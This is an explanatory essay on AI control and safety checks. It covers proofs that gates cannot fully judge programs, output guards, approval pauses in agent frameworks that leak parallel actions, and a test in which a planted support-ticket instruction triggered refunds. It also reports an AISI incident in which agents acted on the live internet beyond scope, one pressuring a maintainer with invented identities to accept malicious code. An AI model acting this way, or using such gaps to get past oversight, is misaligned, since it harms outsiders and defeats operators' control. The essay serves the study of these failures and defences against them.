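Pérez-Acle also proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, certificates can cover a whole category of programs exactly when finite records of events, which a machine could list, settle which programs belong to it. "Has opened the safe" is such a category, since nothing the program does later can undo it. So is "published a signed statement before acting". Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who need certifiable rules to require something the program visibly does rather than something it never does.

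### What every rulebook leaves out

A rulebook is sound if it never certifies a program that breaks the rule. For any sound permitting rulebook, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that it omits. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept for the program itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. A standard theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

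The omitted program consists of the rulebook's own checker plus a fixed amount of extra code, so an n-bit checker gives a program of n bits plus a constant. If that program is added to the rulebook, the enlarged rulebook omits another one. When Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code came to between 938 and 949 characters, so "about n bits" understates the program's length for a short rulebook. The theorem also doesn't establish what share of useful programs a rulebook omits.

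### What a time limit costs

Computer systems usually limit how long a program may run. If the limit is T steps, all of these questions become decidable, because the gate can run the program for T steps and check the result. Reading the code instead may not produce an answer any sooner.

No gate can do so for every program. Consider a program that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts. If the gate returns "permitted" early enough, the program opens the safe. If the gate returns "forbidden", the program does nothing, which is safe. The gate is wrong in both cases. A gate that is always right must therefore take so long on this program that the program has no time left to contradict it, which is roughly T steps as long as programs can simulate one another efficiently. In the worst case, an infallible check of the code is no faster than running the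 program in a sandbox.

The same argument applies to computers with finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a checker could in principle run any program until a state repeats. But for some programs, an infallible checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. With 300 bits, enough to store about 40 letters, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a similar result for AI models. For the simplest kind of neural network, checking an alignment property over all possible inputs is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

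### Typical programs and adversarial ones

These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle ran simulations to see how often ordinary programs cause trouble. The main simulation used 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe stayed shut.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle left out programs that the available methods couldn't classify as safe or unsafe. Those probably include the hardest cases, so the real error rates could be higher.

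For confidentiality, even tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the two longest tests that Pérez-Acle examined closely, every wrongly forbidden program published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one output is ahead of the other, and the difference looks like a leak.

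Pérez-Acle tested eight gates at limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Each test program was written to defeat a particular gate by getting its verdict and then doing the opposite. The gate that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is rare among ordinary programs but certain to arise among programs written to defeat the gate. The finding about ordinary programs is the weaker evidence about AI agents, because agents don't write random strings of instructions. An agent that knows how its gate works and is trying to get past it is much closer to the adversarial case.

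### Policies on what a language model may output

Amer and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, extend the argument from programs to anything a language model might write. They define a guard as a program that sees the prompt and the output, then blocks the output or lets it pass. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and no others. They prove that if the model can produce every finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

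If a program can decide the policy, that program can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To determine whether the policy forbids a given text, a program can search for a prompt that can lead the model to produce it. The search will eventually succeed because the model can produce every text, and the guard's verdict on that prompt and text gives the answer. The policy is therefore decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. This holds even if the guard is a language model.

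Some useful policies are decidable, such as a list of banned phrases. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, and so is one that forbids exactly the programs that would perform a harmful action. A policy against messages that lead their recipient to do harm is also undecidable if the recipient carries out any instructions perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. No person meets these conditions, and Amer and colleagues note that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

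The assumption that the model can produce every string needs the most scrutiny. Real models have a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a table listing the right verdict for each one would in principle be an exact guard. If the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit, but that doesn't rule out building a guard for a particular model. However, the impossibility result only requires that the model can write all the programs that encode the halting problem, not every string.

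The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted output. It passes the permitted texts that come up in that use and blocks everything else. However, we may be unable to find that guard. A low average error also gives little protection when a guard misses some forbidden outputs and an attacker can look for them.

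### A wrong refusal is not a bypass

One of the seven gates that failed in Pérez-Acle's contest forbade everything. It counted as wrong because its opponent would have done nothing once forbidden, even though the safe stayed shut.

A gate can err by permitting a program that opens the safe, which is a bypass, or by refusing a harmless program, which only makes the agent less useful. The theorems on prohibitions prove that no gate can judge every program in advance without sometimes making one of these mistakes, but they don't prove that a gate must ever allow a bypass. A gate can remain sound by being incomplete, and in the proof about omitted programs, the rulebook omits the program precisely because the rulebook is sound.

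The conclusion of the best-known argument of this kind is stronger than its mathematics supports. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues first used the puzzle construction to argue that no algorithm can reliably contain a superintelligent AI. Their proof assumes that containment requires a procedure that decides, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) considers powerful AI systems uncontainable on other grounds, but points out that this proof shows the problem is unsolvable only for arbitrary programs. An operator only needs good evidence about the programs that will run.

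Amer and colleagues argue that a cautious guard isn't automatically safe, because an output it blocks may have contained a warning or a remedy that someone needed. Refusal also can't fulfil a duty to act. If a gate rejects every program it can't certify, the safe stays shut, but the customers get no answer. This matters less for autonomy limits, because they mostly restrict what an agent may do without permission, and refusing when in doubt always complies with a rule of that kind.

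### Refusing by default, or watching the run

Pérez-Acle states exactly when a cautious gate can still be useful. Let P be the set of programs the rule permits, and O the smaller set that the gate is obliged to admit because users need them. The gate has to admit some set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A includes everything the gate must admit and nothing forbidden. A gate that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gate may keep some programs waiting forever, certificates for all members of A are enough. It doesn't matter how the gate treats the remaining permitted programs. The theorem doesn't help if O contains every safe program, because A would then have to equal P.

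Engineers already build gates this way. The Linux operating system can load small extension programs into its core, but a verifier admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Proof-carrying code, the idea behind the travel contract, is another example.

But a simple list can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle classified every possible program in some tiny models, where exact answers are available, and compared the results with those of a crude rule that admits only programs that don't contain the forbidden operation. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe programs in models with three states but only 47.3% in models with five.

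Another option is to run the program and stop it if it tries something forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on named actions exactly if it can see and stop every action. No gate that sees only the program's text can do this. The monitor doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because it can wait until the program tries to open the safe.

The same difficulty arises when the forbidden act is sending a certain kind of text. Suppose an agent may email code to a colleague but must not send code that would do damage. The monitor checks the email before it goes out, but it must determine what the code would do, so Rice's theorem applies again. A second monitor on the colleague's computer can stop the damage there.

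### Languages that cannot express an ungoverned effect

McCann proposes building the separation into the agent's software. Programs can perform any computation, but they can't act. When a program needs an outside effect, it produces a structured request, and a single gate decides whether to carry it out. The gate checks a piece of data, such as whether the request has the necessary permission, rather than everything the program might do. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such checks.

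McCann also claims that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. That is too strong for a monitor that sees the proposed action before it happens, as the result on named actions shows. McCann's own design depends on gates that can tell whether a proposed action would break a policy.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) turns the proposal into a programming language. A program makes requests, called intents, which specify an action, a target, details and the context. Intents are the only instructions in the language that have an outside effect. The gate allows each intent, denies it or refers it to a person, and records the decision. A program could search indefinitely for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and the gate would have to make a decision only if the search ended and the program asked to open the safe.

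Two of the theorems directly concern bypass. The first is that no effect can occur unless the gate has allowed it. The proof goes through the rules that define how programs run and shows that only one of them carries out effects, and that rule requires the gate's approval. The second is that the gate always reaches a decision, as long as the policy consists of finitely many tests that always finish. McCann checked these and several hundred related theorems with Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

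In a simulated trial, an agent handled 200 refund requests and produced 847 intents, of which the gate allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. Because the system had recorded every intent, McCann could replay them with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and found that the gate would have allowed 89 of the 312 intents it had denied. In separate measurements, the gate typically added about half a millisecond per intent.

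The theorem that nothing bypasses the gate follows almost directly from McCann's definition of the language. It is harder to establish that the working system matches that definition. The trusted computing base includes the virtual machine that runs the programs, the tools that turn the verified logic into working code, the operating system and the hardware. McCann compared the verified logic with the running system on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreements, though the work had exposed one real bug early on. Most existing agent frameworks mix computation with effects, so developers would have to rebuild them rather than add a component. A harmful plan may also consist entirely of steps that the policy allows.

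### Rules that software can analyse in advance

Even when a gate judges only data, undecidability can reappear in the rules themselves. Before deployment, an operator would like to know whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that this is undecidable if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer, so a rule can be written to fire exactly when a chosen computation stops. The gate can still apply such a rule to each action, but the operator has no general way to find out beforehand whether the rule can ever block one.

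Ray also identifies a class of rules for which software can always answer the question. In this class, counters only go up, and each test compares a single counter, with or without the proposed amount added, to a fixed number. A rule about individual recipients may use only the record of the recipient in question.

These restrictions reduce infinitely many cases to a finite number. Once a counter passes the highest number in any rule, its exact value no longer matters. For a $500 cap in whole dollars, the analysis needs to consider only the values from 0 to 500 and "over 500". Since one recipient's record never affects another's, following a single recipient is enough to find any possible breach. Ray proves that the memory needed grows only moderately with the length of the rules (at most polynomially), although the analysis may still take a long time.

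The class includes the assistant's payment cap and revocation rule, usage quotas, and requirements to log in before gaining access. It excludes a budget that refunds can replenish, because the counter has to go down again. But Ray's proof of undecidability requires two such counters, so it doesn't rule out analysing a single replenishable budget.

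## The case for claiming a bounded risk instead

The proofs on both sides of this argument concern rules and programs, but a gate in use is also a machine that people install, power and repair, so the payment cap can fail even if its code is flawless. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have worked with this problem for decades. They set an acceptable failure rate, then argue from evidence that the machine stays below it. They don't claim that an accident is impossible, and no record of past behaviour could support that claim, since a machine that has never failed could still fail.

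### Targets in aviation and industry

The best-known target is one in a billion per flight hour, for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems. US rules require any such failure to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) equates this with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, and "on the order of" leaves room for a factor of three. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. For failures that would kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

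The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. In the 1970s, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, aircraft had roughly four accidents per million hours. Attributing a tenth of those to aircraft systems gives four per ten million hours, and the target for all systems together became less than one per ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours. The figure therefore assumes that someone has counted those failure conditions.

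The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Calculations need justified assumptions and generally aren't enough without engineering judgement. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews or mechanics. That should worry any operator who relies on a manager to catch bad refunds.

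Outside aviation, the main reference is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as an emergency shutdown in a refinery. Its highest rating, safety integrity level 4, sets two limits, depending on how often the system is needed. A system needed at most once a year must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously when it is needed, as a table from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs shows. For a system needed more often or continuously, the limit is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, ten times looser than the aviation target. A gate that checks 200 payments a day falls under the hourly limit.

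### What a clean test record can show

Suppose testers send n transfers through a gate, and each has the same unknown probability p of a breach, independently of the others. The chance that they see no breach at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 10,000 transfers without a breach, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 transfers without a breach, or 150 days of the assistant's normal work. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If they find one breach, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

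The same reasoning works for a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ.

| Claim | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1 breach in 10,000 actions | 30,000 actions |
| Below 10⁻⁸ failures an hour (IEC 61508 level 4, continuous use) | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ failures an hour (catastrophic failures in aviation) | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

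In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA analyzed a slightly harder target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. One test copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

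Testing would still take too long if testers fixed each bug as it appeared and extrapolated from how quickly failures became rarer. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take a long time to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

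Littlewood and Strigini also approached the question from the side of belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches t₀ hours of perfect operation, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or have strong reasons to trust the system before testing starts. A developer's good record justifies less of that trust than one might expect. By similar reasoning, if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all ten previous attempts, the probability that it will do so on the next attempt is 11/12.

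IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another part of the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very hard to demonstrate this way.

### When billions of tests are affordable

These durations are for testing at the speed of real use. A flight-control computer already takes ten or more readings a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach their target in 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control.

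AI agents are often slow systems in this sense. An agent that makes 200 payments a day would make 25 billion decisions in three billion hours. A rule-based gate that takes half a millisecond per decision, about the overhead McCann measured, could process them all in under five months on one computer. With a language model in the loop, at perhaps five seconds per decision, the same work would take 4,000 machine-years. A large company could do that in five months on 10,000 machines, though it would be expensive.

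The volume of testing is then no longer the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts are now about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each result is right. Nobody can read 25 billion results, so the oracle must be automated. If it takes the date from the same faulty clock as the gate, it will approve every transfer that the gate wrongly assigns to the next day, and the record will show no failures. The simulated payments must also resemble real ones, with unusual cases in about the right proportion. A clean record applies only to the version tested, because a repair can add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair from operation alone except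 another long run without failures.

Littlewood and Strigini hold that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, although others have wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit. They also hold that a claim needs two numbers, a failure rate and a degree of confidence in that rate. The confidence is easy to overstate. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) describes the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

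### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound treats the tests as a random sample of what the gate will face. Write q(x) for how often input x comes up, and let f(x) be 1 if the gate fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

p = Σ q(x) f(x).

A clean test record limits the failure rate only for the mix of inputs the testers used, and an attacker chooses a different mix. Suppose a detector of personal data misses one email in a million in ordinary use. An attacker who finds a kind of email it always misses can send only that kind. The miss rate is then 100%, even though the original figure was correct for ordinary use.

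Attempts are also not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts are better informed, and one success makes the next much more likely. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, long test runs caught every unsafe program among random ones, but nearly every gate failed on a program written to defeat it. If an agent can recognise a test, its behaviour during the test also may not represent its behaviour elsewhere.

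Testers can still bound the risk if they count attackers instead of inputs. If 20 teams with a stated level of skill, access and time all fail to get past a gate, the 95% upper bound on the next such team's chance of success is about 14%. This is far from one in a billion, and it applies only to attackers comparable to those teams, so it doesn't cover a more capable model released next year.

### What a proof adds

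A proof covers every input, including those a hostile agent would choose, so it does not depend on a sample as testing does. It is therefore most valuable for the cases that testing covers worst.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest fitting proofs into a claim about risk by treating them as evidence for a "probability of perfection". If reviewers are 99% confident that the gate's code contains no fault, the chance that a code fault ever causes a breach is at most 1%, over any number of transfers. A tested rate of 1 in 10,000, by comparison, allows more breaches the longer the gate runs. But reviewers need evidence for the 99%, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

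Their earlier paper identifies two weaknesses in proofs. The first is that people and tools make mistakes in them. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce these mistakes, and small proof checkers have done so. The second is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. A bridge builder covers such differences by adding extra strength. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a slightly wrong assumption can change its behaviour completely.

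### Can a guarantee reach the physical world?

The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, centres on that second weakness. Some of its supporters have proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make a dangerous pathogen, and drones that fly only with a proof of safety.

Critics answer that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of this kind. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. The check ruled out certain errors in the code but didn't cover the parachute, the terrain or a short circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

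The critics think the necessary model of biology is out of reach. To predict whether a new virus would harm someone, they argue, a verifier would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion or so cells, perhaps for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Measuring the starting state would be just as hard. Even with a valid proof, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether the physical machine matched the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. The critics expect AI to help find proofs, but they see much less reason to expect it to help model the world.

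Defenders of the programme reply that a useful model must be sound but needn't be exact. A model is sound if whatever really happens lies within the range it allows. They say a verifier could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without predicting the course of an illness. It could check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and reject anything that might enter one. This would also block some useful gene therapies. One defender has proposed a simpler option, a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

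In case the model is wrong, the defenders add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup system if they diverge. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next step or two, which is much easier than proving the main system safe indefinitely. The defenders recommend the method for areas such as power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because they consider safety in open-ended language too hard to specify.

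The reply is right that a useful guarantee doesn't always need a complete simulation. An approved list needs no model of the body, and it reduces the problem to checking requests at a gate again. But calling a check sound is still a claim about the world. A check for entry into cells would pass a sequence that codes for a toxin, which can do harm without infecting anyone, so the guarantee would cover only infection, not harm in general. Some critics also ask why anyone with a guarantee would want a monitor. A monitor makes sense because the guarantee is conditional, and defenders who accept that are also claiming a bounded risk.

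The critics and defenders still disagree about whether people can build models that are cautious enough to be sound and permissive enough to be useful in the areas where AI is most dangerous. The critics want a large demonstration, and the defenders think the approach is worth funding until there is one. The defenders' view mostly holds for autonomy limits on payments and files, but the critics' view holds for a rule against causing harm.

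### A proved guarantee with its assumptions listed

Self-driving cars provide an example. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, defines careful driving with formulas. A car must keep a safe distance, avoid cutting in recklessly, and take extra care where visibility is limited. A neural network can do the driving while a simple program blocks any manoeuvre that breaks these rules, much as a gate blocks a transfer.

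The rule for following another car shows how the proof works. Suppose the car behind travels at speed v and takes time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The car in front, at speed u, brakes no harder than B. The gap must be at least the distance the rear car could cover minus the distance the front car needs to stop:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

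With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of one second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A car that keeps this distance can't hit the one in front. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 77 metres, and the proof no longer applies at 56.5 metres.

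One advocate of provable safety first summarised the whole result by writing that cars under these rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Readers objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians don't follow formulas. The advocate changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for people who jump out in front of the car, for other illegal acts, and for lightning and meteors. Written out in full, the guarantee is roughly this: the car will not cause a collision, as the rules define cause, provided that

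- its sensors and software correctly identify the road and everyone on it;
- its brakes and tyres perform at least as well as the formula assumes;
- other drivers and pedestrians stay within the behaviour that the rules count as reasonable;
- the program that checks each manoeuvre runs as its designers specified.

A passenger might care more about being in a crash than about who caused it, and the third condition excludes many real crashes. The theorem is still useful, because it shows engineers what to measure. If no violation can occur while assumptions A₁ to Aₖ all hold, then every violation requires at least one of them to fail, so

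P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₖ fails).

The assumptions don't have to fail independently for this to hold. If the sensors misjudge a gap once in 100,000 hours and the brakes underperform once in a million, those two rates alone add up to 1.1 failures per 100,000 hours, and no improvement in the proof will lower the total. Testing can estimate both rates, but it can't estimate how often an assumption will fail when an adversary is trying to break it, as with the agent's isolation in the travel contract, because the adversary decides when and how to attack.

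## Gaps in coverage

A proof that a gate works covers only the actions the gate checks and the harms its rules describe. This can leave a path gap, where an action avoids the gate, and a harm gap, where the gate correctly allows a harmful action because no rule mentions the harm.

For the assistant with the $500 payment cap, the purchase with a saved card is an example of a path gap, and the payments to fifty strangers are an example of a harm gap. Engineers can look for path gaps by inspecting the system. Harm gaps are harder to find because nobody has a complete list of harms to compare with the rules.

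### An approval that pauses only part of the agent

Many operators rely on a person to approve their agent's riskiest actions before they run. Developers usually get this feature from a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and lets an operator pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls stop actions in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

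Khan first set out what an operator would expect of such controls, as a contract with four clauses:

- While a run waits for a person's decision, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the operator has seen a run stop or time out, none of its actions takes effect.

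An action has taken effect once the tool can no longer withdraw it, for example when the tool hands over an email for delivery. The vendors never formally promised to honor this contract. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangGraph's phrase "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole run stops.

None of the six frameworks met the contract. The most serious failure occurs because frameworks run independent branches of an agent's work at the same time, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. Suppose that in one step the assistant prepares a $400 transfer to a plumber and an email confirming the appointment, and its developer expects one approval request to pause both. If the request is on the email's branch, the $400 leaves the account while the user is still reading the draft, and rejecting the draft won't return the money.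 This failure occurred in all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, requests human review only after the tool has run.

A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes within the step that triggers the pause, before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver a decision. To find when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions on parallel branches scheduled for the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own path.

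The frameworks also broke the other clauses. When a run resumed after approval, both versions of LangGraph repeated an action they had completed before the pause, so a payment could go out twice. Three other frameworks resumed without repeating anything, so this failure is avoidable. In every framework, at least one type of tool could still act after the operator had cancelled the run. Three frameworks allowed actions after the time limit, and in CrewAI the timeout error appeared only after the late action had finished.

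These tests used scripted workflows with no language model. To see whether real models trigger the main failure, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each 100 times on each of three tasks likely to cause it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The consequential action went through whenever a model proposed it in the same turn as other tool calls, and the totals differ only because some models did this more often. GPT-4o produced similar results in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and in the JavaScript version of LangGraph (143 of 300).

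The overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Khan chose tasks likely to cause the failure and used a workflow that put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches. A developer who puts the request directly before the action gets the expected protection, as the 363 withheld actions show. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, two models mostly made changes one at a time, although GPT-4o combined several in 9 of the 52 turns in which it made any. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, and none described an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

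Other results suggest the gap still matters. When a task required two separate consequential actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also get a model to produce an otherwise rare plan often. Khan planted a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket, and GPT-4o produced the risky combination of calls in 95 of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7, and a Gemini model in none. Each time a model produced the combination, the refund went out during the pause.

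### What the repair assumes

If branches run in parallel and a request for approval pauses only its own branch, a designer has three options. The framework can make every parallel action wait for the decision, which loses the time saved by running them in parallel. It can let some of them proceed without waiting. Or a component outside the framework's schedule can check each action just before it takes effect. Khan proves that these are the only options, because while the decision is pending, a parallel action is delayed by the schedule, delayed by something outside it, or not delayed at all.

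Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a component of the last kind and runs as a small separate program. Before a tool acts, a wrapper (a few lines of code around the tool) sends SoundGate a message identifying the action and the run it belongs to, and indicating whether it needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. It holds any other action that needs approval until a person decides, and releases the rest. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, the tool doesn't act. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during a pause. The check added about a thousandth of a second to each action.

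Khan states that this guarantee holds only under complete mediation, which means SoundGate must check every call to a tool that can affect the outside world before the call runs. If developers wrap each tool by hand, any tool they forget runs unchecked. Software that scans the code for unwrapped tools helps, but it can miss calls inside third-party libraries and calls that the program assembles as it runs. A stronger method is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect, so the developer finds out before any money moves.

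Blocking the network doesn't stop effects that travel by other channels. A tool might write a file to a shared folder where another program acts on it, or pass data to a program on the same machine through a local connection or shared memory. Khan adds another operating-system filter for these channels. In a test, an unwrapped tool got through on all three channels without the filter and on none with it. If an operator doesn't install the filter, these channels are covered only if developers remember to wrap every tool.

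SoundGate also relies on the wrapper describing each action truthfully, approvals coming from the operator, and tools being unable to exploit a fault in the operating system. The deployment, not SoundGate, labels which actions need approval, so SoundGate immediately releases a payment labelled as routine.

### Counting the paths

Engineers can test a claim of complete mediation by listing the paths and checking each one, but the list may be wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway for tool calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway is in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, where an agent's code can't alter it. Son built both the gateway and the experimental operating system around it, Anima OS.

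The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths passed through the gateway. In July 2026 Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test and counting again:

| Kind of path | Total | Checked by the gateway | No check needed | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available from the agent's sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls (direct requests to the kernel) | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
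| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten paths need no check because they only read descriptive information or don't touch any protected resource. The gateway currently covers 43 of the 49 paths that do need one, or 88%, but that percentage is a poor guide to safety because one open path is enough for a bypass. The other six paths reach protected resources, and Son plans to bring them under the gateway in a later release.

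The correction shows that a claim of full coverage can be unreliable even when it comes from the person who built the system. The new count covers only calls in which the agent waits for the result, and it holds only if neither the sandbox nor the kernel has a fault that an agent could exploit. Son also excludes agents that cooperate by passing data through shared memory.

### When permission exceeds intention

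In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without escaping their sandbox. This happened during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

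In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the task. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary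 for models with alignment training.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, separates containment failures, in which an agent defeats a security control to gain access, from authority failures, in which it uses access it already has for something nobody meant to allow. The AISI case was an authority failure. The agents could post on public websites and write to strangers, but they were meant, roughly, only to download tools and solve the challenge. Similarly, the household assistant's access to the bank account may let it pay anyone, but the user wants it to pay only the household's bills. Rules have to cover the difference between what an agent can do and what it is meant to do, and much of what the user intends is too obvious for anyone to write down.

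In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", meaning that the agent pursues the goal it was given in a way nobody wanted.

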